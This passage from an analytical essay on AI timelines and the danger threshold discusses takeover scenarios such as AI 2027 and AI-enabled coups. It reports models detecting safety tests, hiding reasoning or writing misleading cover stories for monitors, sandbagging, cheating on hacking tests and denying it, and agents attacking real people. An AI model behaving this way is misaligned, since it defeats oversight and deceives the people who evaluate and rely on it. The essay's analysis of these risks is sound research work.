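Manufacturing alone therefore can't explain why Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10 percent chance by the mid-2040s. He allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to a vast number of affordable robots, which leaves 30 or 40 years of his median for developing the prototype and automating the last, most difficult jobs. That seems too long if AI takes over much of the engineering, because his examples of slow progress come from companies whose engineers were human. Erdil doubts that AI will soon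 improve explosively, yet his forecast is much closer to Cotra's. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 and that he expects robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027.

Cotra's ten-year timeline still requires nearly everything to go well at once. Robots would have to become useful soon, last long enough, and spread through mines and small suppliers as well as chip factories. I think a date somewhat later than hers is more likely than one as late as Lee's, unless superintelligence finds a shortcut.

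### How many people does an AI population need?

AI could become much less dependent on humanity without replacing every worker. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do physical work by following instructions from an AI that has the expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing to put up with it.

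Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far that number could fall. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing what the robots can't, as in today's most automated factories. Lee thinks a few thousand could never be enough, because that work is spread all over the world. If AI needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine when a machine jams. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

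The number matters because an AI that needed 20 million workers, about one in every 400 people on Earth, would have to keep a large part of the world economy going to feed, house and train them, and a widespread strike could shut it down. An AI that needed only 5,000 could hold them captive, pay them extremely well or find volunteers who wanted it to win. Cotra therefore considers a fall to thousands or hundreds very important, and wants researchers to map the whole chain and track the number every year.

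Workers' bargaining power would depend on how easily the AI could replace them, as well as on how many there were. Five hundred people who alone understood some vital machine could have far more power than five thousand who only needed to follow instructions, provided the five hundred knew it and could act together. At present, even the tens of millions of people whose work AI depends on have less power over it than their number suggests. Most of them produce electricity, metals or transport for everyone, and couldn't withhold their work from AI without also withholding it from hospitals and homes.

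An AI that needed some people could still kill most of humanity. In an August 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland mentions a scenario in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. The AI would still depend on people, and humanity would not be extinct, but the survivors might never regain control.

### Losing control years before extinction

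*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and his co-authors published in 2025, illustrates how AI could gain control about two years before it kills anyone. This happens in the ending where the United States keeps racing China, rather than the one where it slows its AI development.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Could people regain control? | Could AI survive without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
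| October 2027 | An American company finds signs that its best AI is working against it, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it | Yes | No |
| End of 2027 | That AI has designed a superintelligent successor to serve its own interests | No | No |
| 2028 and 2029 | AI directs people to build robot factories, and the robots build more | No | Increasingly |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon | No | Yes |

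The AI stays at the company rather than escaping. Lifland explains that a runaway copy would have few chips to run on and that people might catch it. By staying and appearing loyal, the AI gets the company's hardware, then growing influence over the company's decisions, and finally influence over the government. People build the first robot factories for it because they want the products and fear falling behind China.

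In the scenario, most people have no real work by 2029 and live on a generous income from the state. They know that the AIs could overpower them, but they grow more trusting with every week that passes without an attack. The AI holds off because it loses little by waiting and wants to be extremely sure that its industry can run without people. Lifland admits that the team didn't think much about the exact length of the delay. Self-sufficiency would let the AI survive human extinction, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to cause it. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 percent, since keeping people alive would take few resources.

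The scenario's 2030 date for extinction is much less well supported than its logic. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that most of the economy in it is automated by about 2029. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories that began expanding at the end of 2027 would spend much of 2028 adding capacity, and that even 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 would be far too few to replace the world's workers. The scenario requires superintelligence to expand production much faster than that. Otherwise, AI might not be able to do without people until the late 2030s.

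A slower build-up of robots would not delay the loss of control in 2027, because that step requires no robots, only people who trust the AI with important decisions. Some forecasts of takeover are therefore much earlier than any serious forecast of self-sufficiency. In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). An AI that took over that soon would still need tens of millions of workers, who could in principle stop it by refusing to work. In *AI 2027*, the workers never try, because the AI gives them no obvious reason to refuse until it attacks in 2030.

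## Could a system become dangerous well before superintelligence?

The AI that takes control in *AI 2027* is better than people at almost everything, but a much less capable one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The danger threshold is the lowest level of ability at which AI could cause an existential catastrophe or help people cause one. There are six reasons to think AI might cross it earlier, or with less notice, than talk of superintelligence suggests. Each has a serious reply, and there is also a broader case that the threshold is further off than it looks.

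### A few narrow skills

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. The definition doesn't mention intelligence. They suggest that any one of three abilities might be enough: outdoing the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers, self-copying and using up resources faster than people could respond, or manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources.

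They compare the second ability to that of a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it, because the virus only has to solve the specific problem of getting past the immune system. People would also be vulnerable if AI began to transform the planet, because we need breathable air, clean water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work on Mars. Many different changes to the Earth could therefore kill everyone as a side effect.

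Two of these abilities are less narrow than they sound. An AI that could outdo all the top scientists together would be close to superintelligent. As for manipulation, Critch and Krueger point out that Hitler's words did a great deal to bring about the Holocaust. But he also had a party, a police force and an army. Only copying is narrow, and a virus can do it because its host's cells supply the machinery. Software can copy itself only onto computers that someone has built and keeps running.

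*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Bostrom, describes another way a single skill could make a system dangerous. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need materials that are very hard to produce, but if anyone could have made one at home, cities might not have survived. An AI that was good at one branch of science might invent such a technology even if it was weak in other areas.

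Narrow AI systems can already design dangerous molecules. In 2022, researchers took an AI that designed drugs and made it seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that it proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons within six hours, some of them perhaps deadlier than any known. But these were only designs on a computer, and a chemical weapon mostly kills people near where it is released. Nobody knows whether any technology, including those not yet invented, is both easy to make and able to end humanity. Humanity could probably survive even what Bostrom counts as devastation, which is the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a halving of the economy for more than a decade.

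### People can supply the rest

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and injured 5,800. The cult already had a motive, an organisation and a plan, so an AI with scientific skill could have made it much more dangerous, even if the AI had no plans of its own.

AI could also increase the number of people able to attempt such an attack. If N people have the ability and a fraction q of them try to use it in a given year, the expected number of attempts is:

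N × q

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens. If one in a million of them tried to commit mass murder each year, we would expect an attempt about every 33 years. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, we would expect about 30 attempts a year at the same rate.

Most of those attempts would probably fail. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its earlier experiments with biological weapons apparently killed nobody. Many of the 30 million would have no laboratory and little practical experience. Even a successful attack would have to overcome the obstacles RAND described before it could cause extinction. The case that misuse brings catastrophe closer is therefore much clearer for a recoverable catastrophe than for an existential one.

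Other people might want to rule the world instead of ending it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, a hardline coup in the Soviet Union failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers and officials might obey such orders. A head of state could replace human staff with AI loyal only to that leader, or a developer could build secret loyalties into a model that many organisations then use. The leaders of an AI company could also keep its best systems for themselves. None of this requires an AI that seeks power for itself, which is why Greenblatt's definition of takeover-capable AI includes AI that would let a small group seize control.

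But a coup in one country would leave other countries with armies and AI of their own. Rulers also die, quarrel with their allies and lose wars. To cause an existential catastrophe, the group would have to defeat or dominate every rival and then make its rule permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI-run censorship and surveillance could make a regime impossible to overthrow. Defeating or dominating every rival would still take a large lead over everyone else's AI. Human accomplices could supply the ambition, strategy or physical labor that an AI lacked, but they would find it much harder to make up for not having that lead.

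### Access in place of ability

An AI that already runs a city's electricity systems can black out the city just by giving a command, while an outsider would first have to break into those systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the general point that an agent that makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions can do more harm if it has more access and works where the stakes are higher.

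A machine with enough authority could cause a disaster without being intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine that came under attack from US warships during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Its captain and political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, and on any other Soviet submarine in the area that would have been enough. A simple program that launched whenever those two officers agreed would have fired, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board, persuaded the captain to wait.

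Access also makes intervention harder. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could be able to shut an AI down and still struggle to control it. They would have to notice that something was wrong, trace it to its source and interrupt the right components while keeping essential services running. If the same AI worked for a thousand organisations, many of them might have to act together. A late shutdown also might not undo what the AI had already set in motion.

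All this depends on people giving AI the access, and they can prepare in case they have to take it back. Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of resilience, one for recovering from the worst AI incidents and one for surviving the harm caused by people's own emergency measures. If a hospital can run for two weeks on generators and paper records, for instance, a government can more easily shut down the local network. Gruetzemacher considers such measures more practical than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or waiting for researchers to make AI reliably share human goals.

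Resilience could raise the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous, even as AI gains access to more systems. But resilience costs money, and organisations often automate to save on the staff who could take over in an emergency. Unless regulators or insurers require backups, AI's access is likely to grow faster than resilience.

### Models the public hasn't seen

AI might also cross the threshold before the public can notice. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release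 them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The internal models were not superintelligent, because they had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

Even a short head start matters when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that keeps a model to itself for six months could have a time horizon this many times as long as the best public one:

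2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

Governments may not see these models either. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

The reply is that keeping a model internal doesn't make it more capable, and can make it less dangerous, because criminals can't rent it and it has no access to its developer's customers. OpenAI also told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down even if that put it at a disadvantage.

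But Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is right, because a company's own AI may work on its code, its security and the training of the next model. The AI in *AI 2027* gains power through this kind of work. Keeping models internal protects fairly well against misuse by the public, but much less against a takeover that starts inside the company or leaders who want the models for themselves.

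### Abilities that tests miss

Testers with access to a model may still not find out what it can do. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in ordinary use.

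In December 2026, AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an AI doing something undesirable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One common safeguard is to have a second AI review an agent's actions and the text in which it plans them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). That text becomes less useful as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitor.

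These findings are mostly about what AI is inclined to do. A model that suspects it is being tested can hide its inclinations by behaving well, but to hide its abilities it must deliberately perform badly. By late 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when told to. It had no evidence that any did so spontaneously, as CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes. A more ordinary problem is that testers may not know how to get the best out of a model. Less visible reasoning lowers the danger threshold because an AI needs less skill to get past a monitor that can see less.

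Tests can also make AI look more capable than it is. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks and found that all five did. Most did not admit it when asked. A model that cheats may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, though the ability to find a way to cheat could itself help an AI escape control. Underestimating a model is the more serious error because it may lead a company to take too few precautions, while overestimating it may lead to unnecessary ones.

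### The last chance to prevent it

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that people planning for AI risk should care less about when AI takes power than about the "point of no return", when they lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk. That point could come years earlier. In one example, a company still has its superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rival companies are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AIs are making so much money that politicians won't slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously.

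Kokotajlo borrows the idea partly from Toby Ord, who applies it to disasters with delayed effects. A society could make catastrophic climate change unavoidable long before the worst of it arrived. Similarly, people could lose their last chance to prevent an AI takeover while existing AI was still far too weak to attempt one.

However, a point of no return depends on who is trying to turn back and what they can do. Kokotajlo defines the point in terms of people who work on reducing AI risk, and they could lose their influence while a government still had plenty.

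Political obstacles can also disappear. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers resisted restrictions for years, but after scientists discovered a hole in the layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. But those governments had 13 years to change course, and the damage grew slowly. If AI-run research compresses several years of progress into one, a normally temporary political deadlock could last too long. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest if AI improves very quickly.

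### The weakest skill sets the date

The case for a later threshold begins with the number of things an AI would have to do well. To take over by itself, an AI might need to hack, persuade, plan in secret and control machines, all at the same time. If t₁ to tₙ are the dates at which it becomes good enough at each skill, the earliest possible date for the takeover is:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

If an AI needs several skills to be dangerous, it won't be dangerous until it has the last of them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence isn't a single quantity, so excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability. For example, an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could still be bad at keeping a secret. This gives some support for expecting a long wait before one system has all the skills it needs.

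Hacking tests show how much one missing skill can matter. The US standards agency NIST tested how well Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, could develop attacks from software flaws. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the previous best model of that kind. But it never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in about 20 of 41 attempts.

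The formula covers only one route to catastrophe, though, and people can supply missing skills. Suppose AI will be good enough at hacking in one year, persuasion in three, secret long-term planning in six and controlling robots in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the route matters:

| Route | What the AI must do itself | Years until possible |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts without human help | Hack, persuade, plan and control robots | 10 |
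| People do the physical work for it | Hack, persuade and plan | 6 |
| A small group plans the attempt and does the physical work | Hack and persuade | 3 |

An AI can't take a given route to catastrophe until its weakest necessary skill is good enough, but it becomes dangerous as soon as any one route is open. Uneven ability is therefore a good reason to expect an AI acting alone to become dangerous later than its best skills suggest, but a much weaker reason to expect a delay if ambitious people are willing to help it.

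Dependence on many steps can also make danger arrive suddenly. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps. If a model has a probability p of completing each step and gets no second chances, its chance of finishing the attack is:

p^32

Suppose an attack takes 33 independent steps, all of which must succeed. An AI that completes each step 90 percent of the time has about a 3 percent chance of completing the attack. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 72 percent. Real attackers can usually retry a failed step, which would make the jump smaller. Still, an AI could go from failing nearly every time to usually succeeding after an improvement that looked modest on tests of individual steps.

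### Hacking as attack and defence

Better AI doesn't necessarily make the world easier to attack if defenders use the same AI as attackers. Cybersecurity is the best place to examine this because attackers and defenders are already using AI to look for the same flaws.

Attackers have certainly gained from AI. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released later exceeded both trends. AISI also found that the leading downloadable models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

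These results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-protected company. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

Defenders have gained too. AISI used leading models to search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes, and made them more secure as a result. The methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful findings. A UK government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, describes efforts to use such models to protect the public sector more widely.

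A simple model shows how the same advance can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has F flaws, and AI has a probability d of finding each one. Defenders search first and fix everything they find. Attackers then search independently with the same AI. The number of flaws they can exploit is:

F × d × (1 − d)

The danger is greatest at intermediate values of d, because attackers find few flaws when d is small, and defenders have already fixed nearly all of them when d is close to 1. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws, first if everyone installs the fixes and then if a fifth of machines never get them.

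| Share of flaws AI can find | Exploitable flaws if everyone installs the fixes | Average per machine if a fifth never do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

Better AI eventually makes the program almost impossible to attack if everyone installs the fixes. If a fifth of machines don't install them, most of that benefit disappears, because each unprotected machine still has every flaw that attackers can find. The last column is an average, but an attacker would choose the unprotected machines.

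Defenders do better if they have stronger AI than attackers. If defenders find and fix 90 of 100 flaws, and attackers find half of the remaining ten, attackers have only five to exploit. Downloadable models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some of this advantage, but the lag has been shrinking.

Attacks on software are much easier to defend against than attacks with disease, because a company can copy a software fix to millions of machines in hours. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. The same advance in AI could therefore raise the level of capability a system needs to do serious damage by hacking, while lowering the level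 it needs to do so with a disease.

### Learning from small failures

People could also raise the threshold by learning from AI's early failures. AISI did this in 2026, after AI agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test designs. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

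That was a quick and sensible response, but pausing was easier for AISI than it would be for a company that would lose customers. The AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after similar incidents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. This is a problem for the whole argument because people can learn only from the failures they notice.

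The failures can also be hard to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident and found that the model often decided on bad grounds that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it said this would harm real people. Stricter internet controls would prevent a repeat of that incident but would not correct the behaviour behind it. Small failures are therefore more likely to delay a crude takeover attempt than a careful one.

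### Ability is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument against early danger. In their view, power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and intelligence alone doesn't provide it. They restated their position in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that AI has effects when people deploy it, not when developers build it. A long chain of events lies between the two: companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

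Each link gives people a chance to intervene. Many limits on AI's power are also outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that even self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI may never be much better than humans at two of the skills most useful in a takeover.

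An AI can't quietly gain control of a system whose operators take decades to adopt new technology, and there is good evidence that adoption can be slow. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the problems this causes are obvious.

However, oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early effects don't imply AI will continue to resemble past technologies. Adoption can also be slow on average but very fast in a few places that matter. The typical ChatGPT user's habits have little bearing on a takeover that begins inside a company such as Anthropic, where AI already takes part in most of the research.

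Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other judgements look less secure than they did in 2025. They thought researchers were nowhere near self-improving AI, and acknowledged that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has since begun to speed up its own development. They also thought keeping AI under control would not be especially hard, even if its goals differed from ours, but Mills's sources say the newest internal models are hard to control.

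Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and power still explains why an AI that outperforms every mathematician has not taken over anything. How much the gap between the two protects us depends on whether AI can use its abilities to gain access nobody meant to give it. The attacks on real systems in 2026 show that it can do this on a small scale by hacking. Nobody has shown that an AI could gain lasting authority over a company or a government this way, and that would probably require a kind of persuasion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain incapable of.

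## How do forecasters put a date on the threshold?

Forecasters estimate when AI will reach a nearby milestone that is easier to define than the danger threshold, such as being able to replace a company's programmers. Almost nobody tries to predict the threshold directly, because it depends on defences, human helpers and access to machines as well as on what AI can do. Anyone who wants a date for the threshold has to add the time between the two, which usually gets much less attention than the milestone.

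People also mean different things when they talk about how much time is left. Mowshowitz lists six possibilities: the time until an AI has some particular ability, until it affects the physical world, until it takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. These events could be years apart, so two people who give very different dates may not disagree.

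Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, comes closest to giving a direct forecast. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. Such a system resembles Greenblatt's takeover-capable AI, although an AI that overthrew one government would still face all the others.

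### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to assume that a steady trend will continue. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, reached 27 hours in the November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the number of doublings needed to reach a work-year is:

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, as it has recently, models will reach a work-year in autumn 2028. If each takes seven months, which Bengio and colleagues reported in February as the average since 2019, models will reach it in mid-2030.

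An error in the starting point would move the date much less than a change in the doubling time would. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster rate. AI Futures Project argues in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a work-year in spring 2028 and become infinite in November 2029. Shortages of chips, money or electricity could slow the trend instead.

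Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to automate research. Forecasters often require more than 50 percent reliability, since an employee who failed at half of all assignments wouldn't keep the job for long. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for replacing a company's programmers from three years of work at 80 percent reliability to one year. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one. One year at 80 percent reliability would therefore require a 50 percent horizon of 8,000 hours, which models would reach in spring 2029 at the faster rate. Three years would require three times that horizon, which would delay the date by only about six months, to autumn 2029.

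The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter. A factor of 20 equals 4.3 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at the recent rate. Reaching a long horizon on ordinary office work would take longer still. Naam's figures put the models' horizon on real work at OpenAI at 16 minutes, at 80 percent reliability. Even if that doubled every 3.6 months, it wouldn't reach a work-year until the second half of 2030, and Naam found that it was growing more slowly.

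A model with a year-long horizon might still be unable to automate research. Researchers spend much of the year deciding which questions are worth asking and whether a surprising result is real, and METR's automatically checked tasks don't measure those skills. A faster programmer also has to wait for experiments to run. If models reach a work-year horizon in 2028, that will be good evidence that they can write nearly all of an AI company's code. It will be weaker evidence that they can direct its research, and very weak evidence that they can seize power.

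### Modelling AI research

A structural model tries to represent what causes progress, so that the trend can speed up or slow down. The best-known current example is the AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*. It measures progress in "effective compute":

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Making a company's algorithms twice as efficient has the same benefit as doubling the computing it uses in training. The model uses forecasts of computing and research staff to calculate how much research they produce and how much that research improves software. AI Futures Project divides what follows into three stages.

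The model first estimates when AI companies will have an automated coder, meaning AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. As AI takes over more of the programming, research speeds up. But growth in computing, hiring and investment may slow at the same time, which would slow research.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all of a company's AI research. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding helps when computing power for experiments is scarce, how good AI's taste already is, and how quickly it improves.

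After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, progress may slow until the company gets more chips. The model's next milestone is AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In the model, superintelligence means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

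The AI Futures Project says its model's conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. This seriously limits the model's use for dating the danger threshold, since a takeover would require much more than skill at AI research. Many of the model's inputs are also intuitive guesses. The team runs the model many times with different values to get a range of dates, and each forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out.

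### The August forecasts

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying only on time horizons to date the automated coder. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding "uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They gave uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift would make human programmers dispensable. A simplified version of the calculation is:

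t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and d is the time uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's central estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. These estimates give about 21 months until the threshold, or May 2028.

The result depends heavily on u, which is hard to measure. In April, Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Putting 4 into the formula brings the date forward to autumn 2027, while 1.2 pushes it back to spring 2029.

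Revenue helps measure AI capability because customers pay for work they find useful in practice. AI Futures Project found that a leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. But a company can also increase its revenue without improving its AI, by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers.

All three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

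These were their overall forecasts for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters nearly agree on how early the threshold could be reached, but the dates by which they think it is 90 percent likely to have been reached are 40 years apart. Lifland, whose median is January 2030, sees a one-in-ten chance that it will not have been reached by the end of October 2070. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies slow it down, the delay won't show that the forecasters misjudged the technology.

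### The November update

Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, based on METR's finding that AI had caused most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

On 10 November, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Since a superhuman researcher is harder to achieve than an automated coder, the 2027 forecast replaces the August medians with much earlier dates for at least Halstead and Lifland.

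They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

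The February date is the least convincing because it comes from simulations that had a very low probability under the model. Those simulations are a good guide to what comes next if the model was sound and something improbable happened, but they may be wrong if the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

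The other methods assume that AI won't speed up research any further, which makes them cautious in one respect. But they rely largely on information about a single company, so their agreement is much less reassuring than agreement between independent sources would be.

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. AI might take over that work and still lack the data to become good at everything else. METR didn't study the step from AI research to other abilities, which is where people who expect superintelligence to take decades usually expect the delay.

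Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A model by Greenblatt implies that if compute for experiments had grown at twice its normal rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would have had good reason to provide more compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of it.

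The staff reports look inflated too. In informal polls in October, Anthropic researchers said that AI made them 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the true figure were even seven, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already provided, so the total speed-up must be larger, but a sevenfold one seems implausible.

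These objections weaken the case for 2027 without refuting it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled came mainly from test scores. But if much of the faster pace came from extra computing for experiments, it will last only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips unusually quickly. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

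Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His view seems to fit the evidence better than treating 2027 as the most likely date.

### Surveys and prediction markets

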